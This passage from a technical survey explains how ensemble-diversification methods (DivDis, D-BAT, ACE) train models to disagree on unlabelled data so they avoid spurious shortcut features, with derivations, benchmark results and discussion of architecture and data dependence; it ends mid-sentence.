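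*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple case. The correct label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are the same or different. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in almost all the training examples. A small network learns to use the shortcut exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, training has few errors left to correct, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the total number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it doesn't. This happens even when there are roughly enough training examples that the network could learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. Preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well if a fixed share of the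 examples contradict the shortcut.

### The set of near-optimal solutions

Lee and colleagues start from the set of all solutions that fit well enough. Let F be everything a given type of network could compute, and L(f) the expected loss of solution f on data like the labelled examples, where *loss* is a measure of how badly its predictions fit the labels. For a small number ε, the near-optimal set is

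F^ε = {f in F : L(f) ≤ ε}.

Testing on held-back labelled photographs doesn't help to choose within this set, because all its members do well on them. In the example, the set includes both the animal rule and the background rule.

The set is far too large to search directly, so DivDis uses a second collection of images without labels, ideally drawn from where the model will be used. It treats two solutions as the same if they give the same answer on every image in this collection. With n images and two possible labels, that leaves at most 2ⁿ distinguishable solutions. This is still an enormous number, but DivDis can now compare lists of answers instead of whole networks. It can tell the animal rule from the background rule only if the collection includes images on which they disagree, such as cows on sand.

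### Training the heads

DivDis uses one network in which most layers are shared and feed several small output layers, called *heads*. Each head makes its own prediction. Each head and the shared layers together form one version, so the versions have nearly all their parts in common.

Each training step takes one batch of labelled images and one batch of unlabelled ones, and calculates three quantities. The first, L_fit(i), is the usual loss of head i on the labelled images. It keeps every head in or near the near-optimal set.

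The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Let P(a, b) be the share of these images that head i labels a and head j labels b, and let Pᵢ(a) and Pⱼ(b) be each head's own shares. Then

L_MI(i, j) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) Pⱼ(b))], summed over all pairs of labels.

It is zero when P(a, b) always equals Pᵢ(a)Pⱼ(b), which is the definition of independent predictions.

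A head could make its predictions independent of the others' simply by giving every unlabelled image the same label. The third quantity discourages this by comparing the head's label frequencies with plausible ones, r(a):

L_freq(i) = Σ Pᵢ(a) log [Pᵢ(a) / r(a)], summed over all labels.

The user has to supply r(a), and can use the frequencies in the labelled data if cows and camels are probably about as common in the new images.

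Training minimises the weighted total:

Σ L_fit(i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ L_freq(i).

The first and last sums cover all the heads, and the middle one covers all pairs of different heads. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training pushes for independence and for plausible frequencies. A training step takes about twice as much time and memory as usual, mostly because the network processes two batches.

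In a small test with points on a plane, two heads first learned almost the same boundary between the classes. After about 100 steps the boundaries diverged, and each head came to rely on a different coordinate. Twenty heads, each limited to a straight boundary, covered the whole range of straight lines that fitted the labelled points.

The method needs unlabelled images on which the rival rules give different answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* objects that nobody may know in advance what images the model will be used on. The more recent *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which presents a method for recognising unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, makes its own second set by blurring each training image with a probability of 0.3. It then trains all the heads to label the clear images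 correctly and to disagree about the blurred ones.

### Independent and opposite predictions

DivDis trains its heads to make independent predictions, which may seem odd when the aim is disagreement. The table shows which labellings the mutual information objective rewards when two heads label 100 unlabelled photographs. Mutual information is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

| Heads' predictions | Both say cow | Both say camel | Only head 1 says cow | Only head 2 says cow | Disagreement | Mutual information |
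|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 bit |
| Similar | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always cow | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Two heads that always give opposite answers have as much mutual information as two identical heads, because each head's answer can be worked out from the other's. Lee and colleagues therefore avoid rewarding total disagreement. If one head relies on the background and another reverses its answers, the second also relies on the background and adds no new information.

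Now suppose the 100 photographs consist of 25 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 25 camels on sand. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree about the cows on grass and the camels on sand, and disagree about the rest. This is exactly the "independent" row. Opposite heads would also have to disagree about cows on grass, so one of them would be wrong about photographs just like those in the training data. (D-BAT, which trains models one after another, rewards disagreement with the earlier models instead.)

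The bottom row shows why DivDis needs the frequency term. Two heads that call every animal a cow have no mutual information, but if cows and camels should be equally common, each head incurs a frequency penalty of 1 bit. But because DivDis calculates the shares from the heads' probabilities, a head that gave every unlabelled image a 50% chance of being a cow would incur neither penalty. Low mutual information therefore doesn't prove that a head has found a new feature.

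Independent predictions are also different from independent failures. When there are only two possible labels, one head must be wrong whenever the two disagree. Two independent heads that each predict "cow" half the time disagree on half the images, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%. If one head is always right, the other is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

DivDis makes it more likely that one head is good, at the risk that another is poor. It isn't designed to produce the pair that Littlewood and Miller hoped for, in which both versions are good and fail on different demands. Two heads that were each 95% accurate on these photographs would agree on at least 90% of them, and the mutual-information term would push their predictions apart. Averaging the heads or taking a vote would waste the advantage of a better chance at one good head, so the adjudication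 has to pick one head and discard the rest.

### Choosing which head to keep

Choosing requires information that wasn't in the labelled images, since all the heads fit those. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

In *active querying*, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, measured as the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. A person labels the few images at the top of the list, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments used two heads and 16 labels.

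This saves labels because an image on which two heads agree says nothing about which is better. For any two heads,

accuracy of head 1 − accuracy of head 2 = P(only head 1 is right) − P(only head 2 is right),

and both terms on the right come from images on which they disagree. In the cow and camel example, one photograph of a cow on sand is enough to decide.

In *random querying*, a person labels images picked at random. The labelling can happen before training, but some of the work is wasted. In the example, half of all random photographs don't distinguish the heads, so five labels leave about a 3% chance of learning nothing. Lee and colleagues also derive a general guarantee. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best and the second best, it is enough to label

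m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random images to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads and 95% confidence, that is about 36 labels if their error rates differ by 50 percentage points, but almost 900 if they differ by 10. The guarantee is cautious, but it correctly implies that choosing is cheap only when the heads are very different in quality.

The remaining option is to look at what each head relies on. Grad-CAM, a visualisation tool, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. On Shah and colleagues' images, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, even when both gave the same answer. Someone who knows that the label is supposed to describe the vehicle can choose between the heads from a single training image, without any new labels. This would be much harder if the rival features overlapped in the image or if nobody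 knew which was right. On the same images, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying needed up to 32.

### When the spurious feature always fits

Lee and colleagues mostly tested DivDis on *Waterbirds*, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is whether the background shows water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A model can fail on such images and still have high average accuracy, so researchers divide the images in the dataset into four groups by bird and background and report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four.

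Lee and colleagues removed the 240 mismatched images from the training data to make the task fully underspecified. They did the same with pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and with MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature then always predicted the label in the training data, but the unlabelled data still contained mismatched examples.

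| What the label describes | Spurious feature | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness | Smiling | 50% | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 50% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 50% | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

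These are worst-group accuracies. DivDis did better than ordinary training on five of the six tasks, usually by a wide margin. Ordinary training did better on wavy hair, perhaps because hair is easier to recognise than cheekbones, in which case simplicity bias would favour the right feature.

DivDis had two advantages in this comparison, the unlabelled images and the labels used to choose a head. Another test on Waterbirds helps to separate them. A plain ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using DivDis's selection stage to pick the better of two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. The labels were of little use without a good candidate to choose. (It is strange that a plain ensemble did so much better than the 7.0% for ordinary training, so the exact size of DivDis's advantage is uncertain.)

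Lee and colleagues also varied the number of extra labels from 4 to 128 and compared DivDis with two other ways of using them. One added the labelled images, all of them mismatched, to the training set. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network as usual and then retrained only its last layer on a small set in which every group was equally common. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128, probably because choosing between two finished heads takes much less information than teaching a network a new rule. But neither of the other methods used the unlabelled images, so the comparison shows that DivDis needs fewer labels, not that it needs less data overall.

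Finding more than two features was harder. In one test, each image combined four smaller pictures from different collections, and all four predicted the label. The researchers trained DivDis with four heads and reported, for each kind of picture, the accuracy of the head that had learned it best. This was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for photographed house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs of objects. Guessing would give 50%. Pushing the heads apart helped them learn more than the easiest feature, but they barely learned the hardest one. Networks trained to recognise each kind of picture directly reached 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%.

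### When the spurious feature usually fits

In most real data, a few examples contradict the spurious feature, and other methods can learn from them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, JTT, which relies on simplicity bias. JTT trains a network briefly, collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. On the original Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes.

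Both JTT and DivDis have settings that somebody has to choose, such as λ₁ and λ₂. The choice is easier with a set of test images that record each image's group as well as its label, because one can then pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, one has to go by average accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the original data. The CelebA task here is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature:

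| | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis did better than JTT on both datasets when the settings were chosen by average accuracy. This matters because labelling the groups requires already knowing the spurious feature. When the settings were chosen using group labels, JTT was slightly better on Waterbirds and far better on CelebA, where DivDis improved only modestly on the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training.

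The CelebA result may be weak because the task doesn't have two rival rules that fit well. Only 15% of the people in the training photographs are blond, so a rule that called all the women blond would get many labels wrong. Gender misleads networks mainly about blond men, who make up 0.9% of the data. Each DivDis head has to fit the labels, so neither can become a pure gender classifier, and pushing the heads apart may make them differ in some way unrelated to gender.

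Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on two medical datasets in which nobody had planted the spurious feature. Some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain, which doesn't help identify patients who haven't been treated yet. The test measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. DivDis improved the AUC only slightly for patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737, and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for those with one.

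The other dataset, Camelyon17, tests whether a network can recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of its labelled training images. DivDis was right 90.4% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with five other methods that use unlabelled images. The best of these, Noisy Student, reached 86.7%. They took the figures for those methods from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which also reports two results they left out. Ordinary training on randomly altered copies of the images reached 82.0%, better than four of the five methods. SwAV, which first trains the network to group similar unlabelled images, reached 91.4%.

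DivDis was therefore about as good as the best method available. Its task was harder in one respect, because its unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues gave the other methods unlabelled images from the test hospital. Their results also show how underspecified this task is. Across runs of ordinary training with different seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 7.4 points at the test hospital.

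## D-BAT: training each new model to disagree with earlier ones

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed D-BAT ("Diversity-By-disAgreement Training") in *Agree to Disagree*. The method trains models one after another and pushes each towards the opposite of the earlier ones' answers. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second learns to fit the same labelled examples while giving different answers from the first on a separate, unlabelled set. DivDis instead trains all its heads at once and pushes their predictions towards independence.

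### A limit on an unknown error

Suppose a model has learned to tell cows from camels by the background, and its owner wants to know how often it will be wrong on new, unlabelled photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one solution is as good as possible on both the training data and the target data, which is the data the model will encounter in use. Without some link like this, what the training labels show might not apply to the target data at all.

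Let T be the set of all solutions that fit the training data as well as possible, and f* a member of T that also fits the target. Let d(f, g) be the share of target inputs on which f and g give different labels. For the first model, f₁,

target error of f₁ = d(f₁, truth)

= d(f₁, f*)

≤ the largest d(f₁, f₂) for any f₂ in T.

The first line is the definition of error. The second follows because f* gives the right label for every target input, so disagreeing with f* is the same as being wrong. The third follows because f* belongs to T, so the largest disagreement with any member of T is at least as large as the disagreement with f*. The last line contains no target labels, so in principle the owner can calculate it.

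The earlier set of 100 unlabelled photographs has 25 of each combination of animal and background. Every solution in T, like the background rule, must be right about the cows on grass and the camels on sand, but it can give any answer on the other 50. The largest possible disagreement between the background rule and a solution in T is therefore 50%. This limit is the same whether the label describes the animal or the background, but the background rule's true error is exactly 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

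The limit is useless if T is too large. When no target photograph resembles the training ones, a flexible enough network could fit every training label and reverse all of f₁'s answers on the target, so the limit would be 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that no limit of this kind is possible without assumptions. They got a usable limit by considering only simple rivals, namely linear classifiers built on what the original network already computes. They assume that the worst of these rivals makes the model look at least as bad as the true labels would.

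In their tests on image datasets, the limit held 75% of the time for networks trained to make the two kinds of data look alike, and 99% of the time for other networks. It usually underestimated the model's accuracy, and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The two most accurate older methods came within 7 points on average, but overestimated accuracy in at least 70% of the tests.

D-BAT uses the same reasoning mainly to find a second model. The member of T that disagrees most with f₁ still fits all the labels, so it may well rely on a feature that f₁ ignored, although the argument does not guarantee that this second model is right.

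### The penalty for agreeing

Training can't search T directly, so D-BAT replaces the requirement to fit the labels perfectly with a weighted total. The second model minimises

loss on the labelled examples + α × penalty for agreeing on the unlabelled ones.

For two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty on one unlabelled input is

−log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that two labels would differ if one drew each at random from one model's prediction. With natural logarithms, some typical values are:

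| First model's probability of "cow" | Second model's probability of "cow" | Probability that the labels differ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalty is high when both models confidently agree, and it grows without limit as both approach certainty. Where the first model gives the two classes equal probability, the penalty is the same whatever the second model predicts, so it doesn't favor either class.

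Pagliardini and colleagues first considered training both models together, but found this unstable, presumably because each model had to disagree with one that was still changing. Training them in sequence keeps the first model fixed and allows any existing network to fill that role. A project manager could do something similar by letting one team finish and then requiring the next to work differently.

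D-BAT trains a third model to disagree with both earlier ones. With only two labels, the third model can't do this on inputs where the first two disagree with each other. If the first two are confident on such an input, the penalties for agreeing with them pull the third model toward opposite labels, and the total penalty is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50%. The penalties then push the third model toward a particular label only on inputs where the first two agree.

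For tasks with more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class to which one of the models assigns the highest probability and groups all the others as "not that class", so the two-label formula applies. Pagliardini and colleagues report that taking the class from either model worked well.

This shortcut can fail when the first model gives its favourite class a probability below 50%. Suppose both models favour the same class and give it a probability of 40%. The penalty is 0.73. If the second model raises its probability for that class to 100%, the penalty falls to 0.51, although the two still agree. This can't happen with two labels, because a model's favourite then always has a probability of at least 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg raised the general objection that D-BAT's loss can be low while agreement is high, and proposed a replacement.

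Their replacement turned out to have a flaw of its own. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, minimising it doesn't always give the best trade-off between fitting the training data and disagreeing on the target, even with unlimited data. They proved that a simpler penalty does:

−log[1 − p₂(the first model's answer)].

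In the example, this penalty rises without limit as the second model becomes certain of the first model's answer. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's own loss has no such guarantee, though they describe the method as successful in practice.

### Colour and shape

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a very small world. Every object has a colour and a shape, each coded 0 or 1. In the training data, colour, shape and label always match. The first model uses colour alone, as simplicity bias would lead one to expect. The second has to fit the training labels exactly and disagree with the first elsewhere:

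| Colour | Shape | In the training data? | First model's answer | What the second model has to do | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes, with label 0 | 0 | Fit the label | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, with label 1 | 1 | Fit the label | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | Disagree | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | Disagree | 1 |

The last column is identical to the shape column. To derive it, the proof averages the penalty over the two mismatched objects:

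½[−log p₂(0 | colour 1, shape 0) − log p₂(1 | colour 0, shape 1)].

This reaches its minimum of zero when the second model is certain of the opposite answer in both cases.

The theorem and its proof use slightly different unlabelled data. In the theorem, the data is uniform over all combinations of colour, shape and label that don't occur in training. Two of these six combinations are a matched object with the wrong label, such as colour 0 and shape 0 with label 1. The model isn't given the labels, so a third of the unlabelled objects look exactly like training objects. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves these objects out of the average because the training labels have already fixed the second model's answers for them. Strictly, it has to, because the penalty is infinite when two models are certain and agree.

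In practice D-BAT uses the weighted total, and the overlap then matters. On an object with colour 1 and shape 1, the labelled data push the second model towards 1 and the unlabelled data push it towards 0. Half the training objects and a sixth of the unlabelled ones are of this kind, so if the first model is certain, the second minimises

−½ log p − (α/6) log(1 − p),

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The minimum is at p = 3/(3 + α). With α at 1, the second model gives the correct label only 75%, and if α is above 3, it gets the training examples wrong.

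Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found the same competition when they used disagreement to calculate an upper limit on a model's error. They trained another classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, and used it to reduce the pressure to disagree on target inputs that looked like training data. In tests that excluded networks trained to make the two kinds of data look alike, this reduced the average gap between predicted and true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points, but the limit held in 93% of tests instead of 99%.

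### Opposite predictions compared with independent ones

Whether D-BAT's loss or DivDis's suits a task better also depends on the overlap. Suppose the unlabelled set contains only mismatched photographs, 50 of cows on sand and 50 of camels on grass. A model that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds give opposite answers to all 100. D-BAT rewards this disagreement as much as possible, whereas DivDis penalises it as much as possible because opposite predictions have the highest mutual information.

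Pagliardini and colleagues demonstrated this with points on a plane. The first classifier used the vertical coordinate, and the two coordinates indicated different labels for every unlabelled point. Maximising disagreement produced a second classifier that used the horizontal coordinate, while minimising mutual information produced a diagonal line that mixed the two. They concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure".

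That conclusion depends on the unlabelled data. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, as in the earlier set of 100, the two good models satisfy DivDis's objective perfectly. D-BAT's objective would then push the second model to misclassify cows on grass, unless the training labels or a small α prevented it.

D-BAT's penalty is a sum over single images, so it works with small batches and, unlike the method of Lee and colleagues, needs no label frequencies. But D-BAT has to train, store and run a separate network for each ensemble member. Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments on the three natural datasets took about two weeks on one graphics processor, including the search for good settings.

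D-BAT trains separate networks, so a feature that one member discards is still available to the others. Pagliardini and colleagues object to methods that put several heads on a fixed, previously trained network, because if simplicity bias has already made that network ignore shape, no head can recover it. This objection applies less to DivDis, which keeps training the shared layers while it trains the heads to differ.

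### Results in 2022

The experiments covered three artificial tasks, in which a spurious feature always matched the training labels, and three tasks that were more natural. In Colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. The other two artificial tasks paired a 0 or 1 with a picture. One used coats and dresses, the other used cars and trucks, and in both the test digit was random. Office-Home, one of the more natural tasks, contains 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs.

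Each entry gives the accuracy of ordinary training followed by that of the better of two D-BAT models:

| Task | Unlabelled images like the test images | Other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle (MNIST–CIFAR) | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | Not tested |
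| Office-Home | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

On the artificial tasks, ordinary training did little better than guessing. (The 27.1% comes from a version with only five digits, where guessing would give 20%.) Just Train Twice gives more weight to the first network's mistakes, so it couldn't have helped on these tasks, where the first network made no mistakes on the training data.

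On the vehicle task, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. A model can disagree about frogs and cats without learning what distinguishes a car from a truck. On Colored-MNIST, however, unfamiliar digits in random colours worked as well as familiar ones, perhaps because ignoring colour is useful for any digit.

Like DivDis, D-BAT needs a way to choose which model to keep. Pagliardini and colleagues kept whichever of the two was more accurate on labelled validation images. On the artificial tasks, the spurious feature was random in those images, so the labels showed which feature mattered. Selection was harder on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, because the validation labels came from a different hospital than the test images.

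D-BAT's 93.1% accuracy on Camelyon17 is higher than DivDis's 90.4%, but D-BAT used unlabelled images from the test hospital. When it used unlabelled images from a different hospital, as DivDis did, it reached 88.8%. The Waterbirds figures aren't comparable, because Pagliardini and colleagues report average accuracy on a balanced test set rather than worst-group accuracy.

Averaging the two models usually lost some of the gain. On Camelyon17, the average was 91.9% accurate, or 85.9% with the other hospital's images, compared with 93.1% and 88.8% for the better model alone. On Waterbirds, averaging lowered accuracy by about a point. On Office-Home, the D-BAT average reached 52.7%, higher than either single-model figure, but an average of two ordinarily trained networks reached 52.0%, so most of that improvement came from averaging.

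The best value of α ranged from 1 on some tasks to one-millionth on Camelyon17. A tiny α makes sense when the first model is already fairly good. On a task with two labels, if the first model is 80% accurate and the second is 93% accurate, they can disagree on at most 27% of the images, so a large α would force the second model into errors. Pagliardini and colleagues also found that large networks needed smaller values, because they can more easily disagree without learning a new feature, for example by recognising which images come from the unlabelled set.

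### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between two models can show that an input is unfamiliar, even if nobody knows which model is right. If one model gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, each is still overconfident, but their average is 0.5, which is as uncertain as possible.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They made artificial images by blending a 0 with a 1, and by continuing the same change beyond either digit until the result resembled neither. Pairs of ordinarily trained networks were uncertain only about blends near the boundary between the two digits. Pairs trained with D-BAT, which had used the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data, were also uncertain about the images beyond either digit, though how uncertain they were varied a lot from run to run. Both kinds of pair were about 99%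 accurate on real digits.

In a second test, groups of four networks learned five classes of photograph, with five other classes as D-BAT's unlabelled data. The groups then labelled photographs from a different collection. Ordinary groups often gave their chosen label a probability above 0.9, as did a method that switches off random parts of one network and averages the results. Most of the D-BAT groups' probabilities were below 0.7. On the familiar classes, D-BAT groups were only slightly less accurate than ordinary groups, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

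AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) describes how the rate at which two ordinary training runs disagree on unlabelled data can accurately estimate their error rate. Disagreement between D-BAT models doesn't provide this estimate, because D-BAT trains the second model to disagree whether or not the first is wrong. In the cow and camel example, the two models disagree on half the photographs even if the first makes no mistakes.

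D-BAT can therefore raise false alarms if its unlabelled set includes many familiar inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) handles such mixed sets by limiting disagreement, so that models differ on unfamiliar inputs but still agree on familiar ones. The ensemble misses unfamiliar inputs if its models disagree too little and flags familiar ones if they disagree too much.

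Someone who can check only a few predictions by hand also shouldn't rank them by disagreement alone. In simulations, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that this caught fewer errors than ranking by *entropy*, which measures how evenly the averaged prediction is spread over the possible labels. Pagliardini and colleagues used entropy in their test on digits. Entropy is high both when confident models contradict each other and when the models are all uncertain in the same way. If two models both give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow, they agree exactly, so disagreement alone wouldn't flag the photograph even though a person should check it.

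## What disagreement training depends on and what it achieves

DivDis and D-BAT each suit a particular kind of unlabelled data, and users seldom know in advance which kind they have. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the kind of data matters, and tested whether using more models helps and how much the results depend on the type of network.

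### How often the old pattern holds in the unlabelled data

The *spurious ratio* is the share of inputs on which the spurious feature indicates the right label. In the earlier set of 100 photographs, with 25 of each combination of animal and background, the background indicates the right animal in 50, so the ratio is 0.5. If every photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the ratio is 0. If every photograph pairs animal and background as the training photographs do, the ratio is 1, and no method of this kind can separate the two rules.

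Benoit and colleagues varied the ratio using images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. They assumed a perfect choice of model from each group, using the test labels to pick the best one. They also wrote a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does, to isolate the effect of the two objectives.

D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. Neither changing the weight on disagreement nor adding models made up for the loss.

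Real unlabelled data may be far from both values. Suppose only ten of 100 photographs break the old pattern, so the ratio is 0.9. The animal rule and the background rule then disagree on ten photographs, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. DivDis would score a pair of heads better if they disagreed on 50 photographs, and D-BAT would score them best if they disagreed on all 100. Both objectives therefore push the models to disagree about ordinary cows on grass, and only the training labels counteract this.

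Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for straight-line classifiers on a square. At a ratio of 0.5, their formula makes D-BAT's second classifier the exact reverse of the first. The second classifier would then get every training point wrong, so the formula shows which way the disagreement penalty pushes but doesn't describe how a model that still fits the labels would behave.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method, ACE, that requires less disagreement. The user sets a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival rules should differ. For each photograph, ACE calculates the probability that the first head labels it "cow" and the second "camel", and the probability of the reverse. It picks the photographs with the highest values, up to the minimum share, and trains the heads to give those opposite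 answers more confidently. It doesn't train the heads to disagree on the other photographs. If the minimum is no higher than the true share, the two correct rules get the best possible score.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets at ratios from 0 to 0.9. DivDis again had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 0. With a minimum of 50%, ACE beat both at every ratio up to 0.5 but did poorly at higher ratios. With a minimum of 10%, ACE was the best method at 0.9. So the user still has to guess roughly how often the rules conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data starts to rise, but they used test results to decide how large a rise should count.

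Daniels and colleagues also found that D-BAT can do poorly when its first model hasn't learned one clear rule. On the original Waterbirds data, where some training images break the pattern, D-BAT identified the bird correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training, 91.0% for DivDis and 92.8% for ACE with the higher minimum. If the first model relies on a mixture of bird and background, a second model trained to disagree with it learns another mixture. When they supplied labels for the background as well, so that each model had its own rule to learn, D-BAT reached 89.6%. The 60.2% result varied widely between runs and is far below the 88.7% in D-BAT's original tests, so the settings may partly explain it.

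### More models and different networks

If two models miss the right feature, training more may not help. Benoit and colleagues tested this on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. With the second-best network they had tested for each method, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether they trained two, three, four or five models. D-BAT leaves its earlier models unchanged, so none of the extra ones improved on the first two. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its performance fell when they increased the number of heads to as many as 64.

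They also proved that a large number of very different models need not include a good one. For example, suppose seven models label four new photographs. Six are each right about a different pair of photographs, and the seventh is wrong about all four. Any two models agree on at most two photographs, so the group is very diverse, but no model is right more than half the time. The same construction gives 2n − 1 such models for n photographs. A large network can fit the training labels and still label new photographs in any way, so the objective alone can't make it learn the right feature.

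In practice, the results depend heavily on the network's own tendencies. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with several architectures and several kinds of *pretraining* (earlier training on other images). The best choice typically beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both Waterbirds and Office-Home, the dataset of everyday objects, and the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy was never the best choice.

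The right network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided ten kinds of photograph into two classes. They then found two spurious rules, one that a simple fully connected network learns readily and one that a ResNet18 learns readily. Both rules fitted every training label. The two sets of unlabelled images differed in which rule was always wrong, while the other rule was right half the time:

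| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | D-BAT with the simple network | D-BAT with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The simple network's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever rule its architecture favours. Opposing that rule leads to the right answer if the rule is always wrong on the unlabelled images, but produces a model that does little better than guessing if the rule is right half the time. The training data was the same in all four cases, so no test on that data could have shown which network to use.

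Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each model in a group a different architecture and pretraining. Littlewood and Miller's theory supports this, though the gain would depend on finding architectures that tend to learn different features.

### Language models

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis tried to make networks learn different features without data from the setting where the networks will be used. One method trains a network, finds the strongest patterns in its weights, and prevents the next network from using them. On the digit and vehicle images, the first networks ignored the vehicles. After several rounds, swapping cars and trucks raised the error above 70%, which shows that the later networks had come to rely on the vehicles.

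On larger image classifiers, this method did little better than retraining with new seeds, apparently because a network could store the same features in a rearranged form. Yunis then penalised networks for having similar internal representations of the same images, and trained a simple classifier on their combined features to recognise 100 new categories. The classifier was 35.7% accurate with the penalty and 29.8% without it.

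The same penalty didn't help language models. Yunis trained groups of six on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, measuring how badly they predicted the text:

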